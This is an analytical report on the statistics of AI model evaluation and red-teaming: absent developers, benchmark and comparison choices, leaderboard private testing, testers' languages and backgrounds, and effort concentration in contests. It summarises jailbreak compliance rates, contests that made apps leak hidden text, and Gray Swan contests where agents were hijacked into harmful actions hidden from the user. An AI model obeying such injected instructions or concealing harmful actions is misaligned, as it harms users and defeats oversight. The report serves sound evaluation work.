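| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks | Most secure version complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests under a common jailbreak; American models, 8 per cent |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Behind leading American models on software and cyber tasks | Agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English |
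| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier | Resisted all published hijacking attacks, but never refused to help develop exploits |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32 per cent on an exploit benchmark; top American models averaged 76 per cent | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks |

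A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak figures for DeepSeek show how much one missing developer could matter. Suppose a voluntary programme tested three developers whose models each complied with 8 per cent of malicious requests, while a fourth, whose model complied with 94 per cent, did not take part. The programme would report an average of 8 per cent, but the average for all four would be 29.5 per cent.

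The results for GLM-5.2 give reason not to assume that every absent developer is like DeepSeek. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the published attacks hijacked the model, that is, got it to abandon its user's task for an attacker's. The model also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even under a jailbreak. But it answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. Leaving out Z.ai would therefore bias some averages much more than others.

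CAISI also chooses prominent Chinese models rather than a random sample from developers that don't take part, so its results are weak evidence about an American company that declined, or about a firm of Tenbury's size. Chinese developers differ from CAISI's partners in more than their willingness to take part, since most of the models that CAISI tested were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed.

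### Which tests count

When a developer does not take part, evaluators have further choices to make, including which benchmarks to use. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI (2026) placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

On the nine benchmarks in CAISI's main table, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one science test, and lost on the other five. Its three largest deficits, of 14 to 17 percentage points, came on tests for which DeepSeek had not reported results. These tests cover hacking puzzles, abstract reasoning and rewriting programs in another language. Two of them were not public, so their questions were less likely to have been in the model's training data. CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the tests on which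 V4 Pro did worst.

CAISI combines the scores using a method from school examinations, which treats models as students and tasks as questions. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between ability and difficulty. A lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 rated 999 and V4 Pro 800, so on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four.

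The result also depends on how the scores are weighted. In a plain average of the nine scores, V4 Pro is 4.8 points behind Opus 4.6. Giving each of the five subject areas equal weight, as CAISI's method does, widens the gap to 7.7 points because the three mathematics tests then count for less. Weighting the subjects equally seems reasonable for a general ranking, but a company that wanted a model for mathematics would have reason to prefer V4 Pro.

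### Which models to compare

The choice of American models is the weakest part of the 2025 comparison. All four came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had signed agreements with the centre in 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* notes that xAI's Grok was missing, and so were Google's models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, nevertheless said the report was clear that "American AI dominates".

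Only one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight. A company that wants to run a model on its own computers can't choose GPT-5 or Opus 4, so the relevant American alternative is gpt-oss. In the scores that CAISI (2025) published with its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks, and Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on seven. Gpt-oss is a much smaller model, so this isn't an even match either. But the results support only the claim that the best closed American models were ahead, not that American models were better in general.

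Cost comparisons depend just as much on which models are chosen. In 2025, CAISI reported that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini, the small version of OpenAI's flagship. For its comparison with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI said it excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was usually cheaper than that model, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more.

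The evaluation of Kimi K3 was less open in this respect. Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models that averaged 76.2 per cent were unnamed. Two weeks earlier, the highest American score CAISI published on the same benchmark was 57.2 per cent, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the unnamed group probably included newer models. Against Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 would have been 25 points behind instead of 44. Changes in the set-up could explain part of the difference, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in its own report but 24 per cent in the one on Kimi K3.

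### The government's interest

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and it describes its work as part of an effort to secure American leadership in AI. Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Congress has taken up the same cause. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report whose foreword compares Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Its recommendations begin with building an American alternative. The report also found that the United States lacked an open-weight model that could compete on price and performance, which is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's message a year earlier.

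An agency in this position has a motive to find Chinese models weak, unsafe or both. That doesn't make its measurements wrong, and some of its practices are evidence against deliberate bias. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's and Z.ai's own scores on a science benchmark to check that it was running their models properly. It used Z.ai's preferred instructions for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without them. It has also published results that favour the Chinese developers, including V4 Pro's lower costs, and shared the work on Kimi K3 with UK AISI.

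Outside tests are a better check than good practice, and their results on politics are more mixed. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. For the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* Some Chinese models readily criticised their government, including GLM-5.3 Flash, which answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights. This is a reason not to extend CAISI's finding about DeepSeek to Chinese models in general, though it does not contradict that finding, because Ozerov tested later models.

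### Bare models and finished products

Even when the right developers take part, their results may not be comparable, because they can submit different kinds of system. Entries at the 2023 DEF CON challenge ranged from lightly trained research models to products with protections. The organisers acknowledge in their report, as reproduced by OODA Loop, that the systems "were not equivalent".

Suppose two companies have models that each give a harmful answer to 20 per cent of attacks, and one company adds a filter that catches three-quarters of those answers. Testers will record 20 per cent for the unfiltered model and 5 per cent for the filtered one, although the underlying models are equally safe. In an evaluation of eight such models, the average would be 12.5 per cent if four had the filter and 8.75 per cent if six did, even though the models themselves were unchanged.

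The organisers replied that the mixture largely represented what was available to users at the time. That is a fair defence of an event meant to show the variety of systems, but the average still doesn't reflect what people use. Most people use finished products and few use research models, while the weight of each in the challenge depended on the companies' choices.

CAISI faced the same problem when it tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. It tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get, but the Chinese models had no safeguards beyond their own training. CAISI chose this setup because a company that downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it without additions gets only the safeguards trained into the model. The comparison is right for such a company, but it can't show whether Z.ai trains its models less carefully than OpenAI does. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's own online service might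 give different results.

### Many private versions on a public leaderboard

A developer that can test several versions and publish only the best score has a further advantage. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public leaderboard with no government involvement. Anyone can enter a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the operators turn the votes into a score for each model.

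Meta's Llama 4 drew attention to the problem in April 2025, when the version with the high score was not the one that people could download. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the operators saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the high-scoring version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

The same month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before the release. The study covered about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Google had ten private versions between January and March 2025, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this interest.

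Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

### The best of 27

The highest of several scores tends to be too high, even when all the versions are equally good. Each score is the model's true level plus a random error, which depends on who voted and what they asked. The standard deviation measures the typical size of these errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, any one version has a 2.3 per cent chance of scoring at least two standard deviations above its true level. With 27 versions, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46 per cent. On average, the best of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard deviations too high.

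The two copies of the Cohere model each had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If those are 95 per cent margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the advantage grows as follows.

| Equally good versions tested | Best score's average excess, in standard deviations | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |
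| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Most of the advantage comes from the first few versions. A developer with 27 versions gains only 5 points more than one with ten, but 22 points more than one with a single entry. That is larger than the gap that had four models in it. More votes reduce the advantage, because the error halves when the number of votes quadruples.

In practice, versions differ in quality, so some of the gain is real. Suppose the versions' true levels and the voting errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 27 scores will then be about 28 points above the versions' average true level. About 14 of those points will be luck, and the other 14 will reflect a better model, which will benefit users if the developer releases it.

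### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of the paper. Its strongest objection is that Singh and colleagues arbitrarily chose the spread of scores in a simulation where ten private versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A gain of that size would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than the voting error in the Cohere experiment. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is also inconsistent, since elsewhere it gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

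They are less convincing about the two identical copies. They correctly point out that the margins of error overlap, so the 17-point difference could easily be chance, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this kind of chance.

The operators also argue that new votes soon remove the bias, but how soon depends on how they treat the old votes. If a model's score is 20 points too high by chance after 2,000 votes, and another 2,000 votes count equally with them, the score will still be about 10 points too high. The error would disappear at once only if the operators discarded the old votes.

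New votes also can't remove an advantage a model may have gained from training on the leaderboard's questions. When Singh and colleagues entered three versions instead of one, the share of questions they could collect rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. In a separate experiment, they increased the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, and its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The leaderboard's operators object that this benchmark uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be much smaller.

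The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. The operators reply that the policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it, capacity permitting. They say they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Even if every developer may test privately, the policy still favours large companies, because a firm has to be able to build 27 versions before it can test them.

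### Later rule changes

The operators have since changed several rules. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in votes, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. Since June 2025, retired models go on a public list, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. In September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the operators began to mark a score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously before release. The mark stays until enough new votes arrive. This rule is stricter than the operators' original plan, which applied the label only when more than ten versions were tested in parallel.

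By April 2026, Arena also had a rule against the kind of substitution that occurred with Llama 4. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score published before the full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the operators remove the model until they can retest it.

Singh and colleagues asked for two further changes that Arena has not adopted: a limit on private versions, for example three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before testing ends. Readers can see that a score is preliminary but not whether the model was the best of two versions or of 27, so they can't estimate how much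 luck raised the score.

A government organiser can remove the luck more simply. For example, the housing ministry could let Tenbury test any number of versions on practice questions, require it to name one before the trial, and score that version only on new questions.

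## How the testers' languages and backgrounds change what is found

Even after Tenbury names the version it will enter, its result depends on who tests it. A tester's background affects which problems they think to look for and which answers they judge harmful. None of the ministry's volunteers asked about an eviction letter in Bengali, though a Bengali-speaking tenant might have done so at once. If the chatbot told someone to ignore a solicitor's letter, a tenant who had once lost a home by ignoring one might report the answer, while a computer security student might not.

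Kennedy and colleagues repeat a common criticism of developers' own red teams, that they are too uniform to find every kind of harm and that they rely on the developer's categories instead of ones users might choose. Kennedy and colleagues recruited openly for the ARIA contest partly for this reason. Two contests in Singapore, a joint test by several governments and a set of rated conversations from Google give some idea how much testers' backgrounds matter.

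### Singapore's 2024 challenge

In November 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's digital regulator, brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries to look for cultural stereotypes in the answers of four language models. It ran the event with Humane Intelligence. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the experts worked in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, and a partner institute in each country helped find them. According to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), each country sent five testers and one annotator, who judged the testers' submissions. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December.

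The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and SEA-LION, which the research programme AI Singapore built for South-East Asian languages. Each country tested three of the four under code names, so differences between countries' results may partly reflect differences between models.

Before the contest, the experts voted on the kinds of bias that mattered most in their countries. IMDA based the discussion on BBQ, a common set of test questions about bias in the United States. BBQ has no category for caste, which was India's first priority, or for region, which was among the top three priorities in five of the nine countries.

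| Country | Priorities |
|---|---|
| China | National identity, region, gender |
| India | Caste, religion, gender |
| Indonesia | Socio-economic status, region, religion |
| Japan | Gender, socio-economic status, race or ethnicity |
| Malaysia | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| Singapore | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| South Korea | Gender, region, physical appearance |
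| Thailand | National identity, socio-economic status, region |
| Vietnam | Region, gender, age |

The same word can also mean different things. The Vietnamese experts who raised age bias were worried about prejudice against the young.

Outsiders can miss some stereotypes. A Singaporean tester asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. The tester recognised three local stereotypes and reported the response, which a tester from Las Vegas would probably have read as an ordinary story.

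The testers in Singapore flagged 2,209 answers in half a day, and the annotators accepted 1,335 of them as harmful. The organisers had told testers to write as ordinary users would, not as attackers. Even so, 86 per cent of the accepted answers came after a single prompt, although the scoring also rewarded short conversations.

| Kind of bias | English: accepted out of flagged | Regional languages: accepted out of flagged |
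|---|---|---|
| Gender | 103 of 218 (47%) | 245 of 352 (70%) |
| Region or national identity | 88 of 180 (49%) | 214 of 330 (65%) |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 115 of 207 (56%) | 190 of 298 (64%) |
| Socio-economic status | 67 of 145 (46%) | 186 of 281 (66%) |
| Concerns specific to a country | 35 of 79 (44%) | 92 of 119 (77%) |
| All | 408 of 829 (49%) | 927 of 1,380 (67%) |

As at DEF CON in 2023, these shares of flagged answers don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. IMDA also reports that gender bias made up 26 per cent of accepted answers, more than any other kind, and suggests that such figures could help developers decide which safeguards to strengthen. But gender also made up 26 per cent of the flagged answers, so its high share mostly reflects what the testers looked for.

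IMDA suggests that safeguards against cultural bias may be weaker outside English. That may well be true, but different people also judged the two columns. Staff affiliated with IMDA judged the English answers, while each country's own annotator judged the answers in its language. A Singaporean official may not recognise an insult that is obvious to someone in Hanoi. The gap between the columns is widest, at 33 percentage points, for concerns specific to one country, where an outside judge would have the most trouble. Practice may also have widened the gap, because the English round came first and testers could reuse its prompts in the second.

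The results by country are harder to interpret. IMDA found that the models did significantly worse than in English in every regional language except Mandarin and Hindi. According to the University of Tokyo's account, the teams from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and India found harmful answers easier to get in English, while the other five, including China's, found them easier to get in their own languages. IMDA's *Stress-testing AI* also acknowledges that some countries found English easier. The testers' impressions conflict with IMDA's results for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and China. The two may measure different things, since the testers were describing how hard they had to work and IMDA was counting how many of their submissions the annotators accepted.

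Annotators had trouble with borderline cases. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked for help finding a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester flagged this as too narrow, but IMDA argues that many Indians look for a partner from their own region, so the answer may have been sensible. Other prompts forced a model to choose between two groups, and IMDA suspects that the model sometimes picked the first one named. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask who gets to define problematic behaviour in exercises like these. In Singapore, local experts chose the kinds of bias to look for, but the organisers wrote the annotators' guide and judged everything in English.

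### The 2026 edition

For the second challenge, in January 2026, IMDA and the security company Terra Systems asked testers to make simulated applications leak a hidden piece of text. Judges could check whether testers had obtained the text, and didn't have to decide whether an answer was offensive. The event had more than 80 participants from 14 countries, with Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines joining the original nine. It was by invitation only, and each country's partner institute nominated five testers who were proficient in English and a regional language.

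Everyone attempted the same seven challenges in both languages. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates per attempt for four broad approaches.

| What the testers exploited | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between languages | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual forms of text | 22% | 53% |
| Social and cultural conventions | 38% | 26% |
| Misleading context | 46% | 47% |

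IMDA concludes that most approaches worked better in regional languages. The difference is large in one row, moderate in another and negligible in the last, and English did worse on social and cultural conventions. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes the applications as "far more secure" in English, which fits only the second row well. The testers' English may also explain part of the difference. If most were more fluent in their regional language, they may have been less persuasive in English, and native English speakers might have succeeded more often.

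Local knowledge mattered even when the tasks were identical. Singapore's testers found that colloquial Malay worked better than formal Malay translated directly from English, so a test using only translated prompts could have missed the weakness. The Vietnamese team finished its easy challenges within half an hour, but its strategy was less successful in other languages, such as Malay. Testing by one country's team is therefore a poor substitute for testing by another's.

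According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), one tester needed over an hour and 58 attempts to get an application to leak in English, but succeeded immediately in Khmer. IMDA also found that applications could respond differently to the same prompt, so the quick success may have been partly luck.

A similar problem occurred in a real product. Kasikorn Business Technology Group, the technology arm of a Thai bank, entered a staff-benefits chatbot in Singapore's assurance programme. Testers tried it in Thai, Thai in Roman letters, English and a mixture of Thai and English. The bank's team had expected a routine check, but GovInsider reports that a request in Thai led the chatbot to name specific shares in a reply that could pass for investment advice.

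### The same questions in ten languages

A joint test by government institutes fixed the questions in advance, so the results did not depend on what each tester thought to ask. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the work for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with institutes or government offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources first published its page on the exercise, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, in February 2025. The full account, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), followed about a year later.

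The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They gave these prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Human annotators then decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

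On average, 85 per cent of one model's answers and 74 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Most other languages did slightly worse than English, but all stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. The models scored lowest on resistance to attacks, falling to about 50 per cent for at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy the usual order was reversed, with English scoring about 8 per cent below the best other language for one model and 14 per cent below it for the other. In Cantonese, which the institutes tested only on privacy and intellectual property, answers were worse than their English counterparts as often as they were better.

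Vij and colleagues also checked how much of the difference came from the annotators. In over 80 per cent of the cases where an English answer and its counterpart in another language got different verdicts, the answers differed in content, so the annotators' subjectivity accounted for less than a fifth of the mismatches. However, most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking, so one unusually strict person could have shifted a language's score.

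Even a native speaker's judgment depends on which laws and social norms they apply. Canada's team translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong, but judged the answers by Canadian law and the norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts about wrongdoing no longer tested what they were meant to. The models also tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt refusal would seem impolite. An annotator who didn't know this might mistake a polite refusal for a willing answer.

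Using an AI model as the judge saves labour but adds the model's own bias. The AI judge's ratings differed from the human annotators' on 19 per cent of Japanese answers, 15 per cent of Telugu and 11 per cent of Mandarin, and on less than 5 per cent in four of the ten languages. In the most common disagreement, the AI judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites these gaps. An organiser that scores every language with one AI judge could mistake the judge's weakness in Japanese for a difference between models or languages.

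### The same answers, with different raters

Researchers can isolate the effect of judgement by showing the same answers to people from different backgrounds. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) did this with conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In the smaller of its two sets, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations for harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most such projects.

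Raters from some backgrounds agreed among themselves more than raters from others. On one measure, Latino raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. On two other measures, white raters agreed more than other groups and multiracial raters agreed less. These findings concern agreement within a group, so they don't show that any group was stricter than another. The groups were also small, with 13 multiracial raters and 21 to 25 raters in each other group.

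Aroyo and colleagues also cite earlier work by Goyal and others, which found that African American and LGBTQ raters differed from raters who belonged to neither group, by a statistically significant margin, in how toxic they judged comments to be. With enough data, though, a gap of one or two percentage points can be statistically significant and still make almost no difference to a product's score.

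When two groups' views differ widely, a small panel's verdict depends heavily on who sits on it. Suppose 60 per cent of tenants and 30 per cent of landlords consider a certain answer about repairs harmful. If panels of three decide by majority, a panel of tenants will call the answer harmful 65 per cent of the time, and a panel of landlords 22 per cent of the time. Averaging the two groups' views would hide the disagreement, which might be the most useful thing for a housing association to know.

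### Background and expertise

Much of what looks like an effect of background may come from expertise. A Vietnamese linguist who finds a stereotype has both grown up with the language and studied it professionally, and researchers can't separate the two effects using Singapore's 2024 results. The DICES dataset includes labels from online safety specialists and ordinary raters, so researchers can compare how the two groups judged the same conversations. The comparison doesn't show how expertise affects finding problems, because all the raters judged conversations that other people had started.

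The 2024 challenge allows a rough comparison of invited expert testers with a wider group of online participants, who were presumably less expert on average. Annotators accepted 60 per cent of the answers that the invited testers flagged and 61 per cent of those that the online participants flagged, so by this measure expertise made almost no difference. But the 45 invited testers averaged about 30 accepted answers each in half a day, while the 308 online participants averaged about six each over 12 days. Expertise probably explains only part of this gap, because the invited testers had also received training and had a fixed time to work, and some of the online participants may hardly have started.

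An organiser could separate the two effects by recruiting four groups and having each test the same chatbot for the same length of time. In this invented example, each figure is the average number of real faults one person finds in an hour.

| | English speakers | Bengali speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 2 | 4 |
| Housing lawyers | 5 | 7 |

Testers who speak Bengali find two more faults, and those with legal training find three more. If the organiser had compared only English-speaking tenants with Bengali-speaking lawyers, it would have seen a difference of five faults and might have attributed all of it to language. It would then have recruited more Bengali speakers, even though lawyers would have found more faults.

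### Reweighting the results

An organiser that knows its testers differ from the users can sometimes correct the result afterwards by weighting each group's failure rate by its share of users. Suppose a chatbot fails 5 per cent of tests in English and 20 per cent in other languages. If 80 per cent of the tests are in English, the measured failure rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 per cent. But if only 40 per cent of users write in English, the failure rate for users overall will be 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 14 per cent.

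Reweighting gives each test a weight equal to its language group's share of users divided by the group's share of tests. English accounts for 40% of users and 80% of tests, so each English test gets a weight of 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5. The other languages account for 60% of users and 20% of tests, so each of those tests gets a weight of 60 ÷ 20 = 3. The calculation below applies these weights to 1,000 tests.

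| | Tests | Failures | Weight | Weighted tests | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 40 | 0.5 | 400 | 20 |
| Other languages | 200 | 40 | 3 | 600 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 | | 1,000 | 140 |

The corrected rate is 14 per cent. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 200 tests now represent 60 per cent of the users. If the tests are independent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. If the organiser had run 400 tests in English and 600 in other languages, the margin would have been about 2.1 points.

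The organiser also needs to know which languages the users write in. Tenbury could find this in its chat records, but the ministry would have to ask for them. The records may be misleading, because tenants who got a useless reply in Bengali may have switched to English or given up.

### Missing groups

Reweighting can't correct for a group that is absent. If every test is in English, the weight for other languages would be 60 divided by zero, which is undefined. As with developers that stay out, the organiser can only give a range for the overall failure rate. Here it runs from 2 per cent, if the chatbot never fails in other languages, to 62 per cent, if it always does.

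A broad category can hide the same problem. Suppose the "other languages" are Polish and Bengali, each with 30 per cent of users, and the chatbot fails 10 per cent of the time in Polish and 30 per cent in Bengali. If all 200 tests outside English happen to be in Polish, the reweighted failure rate will be 8 per cent, while the actual rate across users will be 14 per cent. The weights are correct, but the calculation applies the Polish failure rate to Bengali users.

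Singapore's team tested in English and Malay at both events. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) lists Chinese, Tamil and Singlish, a local creole-like vernacular, among the country's other languages, and notes that people often mix them. China's team tested in Chinese, but its members may not know the expressions that Chinese-speaking Singaporeans use. Weighting the Malay results could not produce an estimate for Singaporeans who write in Tamil.

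Organisers cannot check how well a language model imitates a missing group without real answers from that group, which they do not have. *SimBench* (2025) tests how well models can simulate human answers, partly with the larger DICES set, which has 173 raters from the United States and India.

### Diverse and representative pools

A diverse pool includes people from many groups, but it is representative only if their proportions match those of the users. Aroyo and colleagues designed DICES to be diverse. They wanted equal numbers of raters from four racial or ethnic groups so that they could compare the groups. Of the final raters, 24 per cent were white, compared with well over half of the US population, and nearly half belonged to Generation Z. An unweighted average of their ratings would therefore be a poor estimate of what Americans as a whole think. The Singapore challenges likewise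 had five testers each from India and Singapore, although India has more than 200 times as many people.

Equal groups can also make a product look worse than it is for most users. Suppose 80 per cent of Tenbury's users write in English, 15 per cent in Polish and 5 per cent in Bengali, and the chatbot's failure rates are 5, 10 and 30 per cent. If testers run the same number of tests in each language, they will measure an overall failure rate of 15 per cent, while the rate for the average user will be 7 per cent.

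If the ministry can run only 300 tests, it should still prefer the equal pool. That pool includes every group, so the ministry can reweight the results to get 7 per cent. It also provides 100 tests in Bengali, about 30 of which will fail. A representative pool would provide only 15, too few to reliably tell a failure rate of 30 per cent from one of 10 per cent.

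## How skill, prizes and uneven effort change what is found

Some people test for an hour and others for two weeks, so the failure rate may mostly reflect the work of a few testers, even if the ministry's testers match the tenants in language and background. In an open contest, testers also choose which products to attack and when to stop. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from contests run by Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, with support from governments and AI developers.

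### Two large contests

In March 2026 Gray Swan, together with CAISI, UK AISI and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, published *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of one contest. In the contest, 464 people tried to hijack AI agents, models that act for a user by, for example, sending emails or editing code. In most scenarios an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of this.

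UK AISI was the main sponsor of a larger contest in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the set-up, and Gray Swan (2025) published the number of attempts and successes for each model.

| | Spring 2025 | Published March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | 62,000 | 8,648 |
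| Successes per attempt | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Lowest and highest rate for a model | 1.5% and 6.5% | 0.5% and 8.5% |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the contest published in 2026, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates describe particular models at one point in time, under conditions that favoured the attackers. Testers could see much more of each agent's work than a real attacker normally would, and Gray Swan asked developers to turn off their extra filters.

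The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Testers in the later contest could try an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 submissions. A similar difference may explain why *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall rate of 12.7 per cent for the 2025 contest, although the published totals imply 3.5 per cent.

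### A few busy people

In the later contest, the top 50 participants accounted for about 88 per cent of both attempts and successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, while the other 414 people averaged about 79. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

The two equal shares suggest that effort mattered more than skill. If the same 50 people led on both counts, they succeeded in about 3.2 per cent of attempts, the same rate as everyone else, and found more mainly because they tried more often. They may still have been more skilled if they spent more of their time on the harder models.

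The 2025 results were also concentrated among a few testers. The top ten, about 0.5 per cent of participants, had 8,955 successes, at least 14 per cent of the total. Many testers find nothing. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that only 1,179 of 4,508 testers had a success, though it does not specify which contest or contests these totals cover.

One person's discovery can change the results for several models. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that had worked in at least three scenarios. Four of these groups each came from a single person. The largest worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The success rates of attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the time testers discovered such widely applicable attacks. Both models might have looked safer if one participant had not taken part.

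This makes the results less certain than a reader might assume from the number of attempts. For scenarios in which agents used tools such as a shopping site or a calendar, Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.68 to 4.96. The interval is so narrow that they seem to have treated every attempt as independent. But most attempts came from about 50 people, who could reuse whatever had worked before, so a second contest with different people could easily produce a rate outside that range.

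### Rates per attempt and per person

Pooling all attempts gives more weight to testers who make more of them. Suppose one expert makes 1,000 attempts on Tenbury's chatbot and succeeds 10 per cent of the time, while 99 novices make ten attempts each and succeed 1 per cent of the time.

| | People | Attempts | Expected successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
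| Novices | 99 | 990 | 9.9 | 1% |
| Pooled | 100 | 1,990 | 109.9 | 5.5% |

The pooled rate is 109.9 ÷ 1,990, or about 5.5 per cent. The average rate per person is (1 × 10 + 99 × 1) ÷ 100, or about 1.1 per cent. The pooled rate is higher because the expert, one of 100 people, made about half the attempts. The expert's rate therefore has about half the weight in the pooled rate, but only a hundredth of the weight in the average per person.

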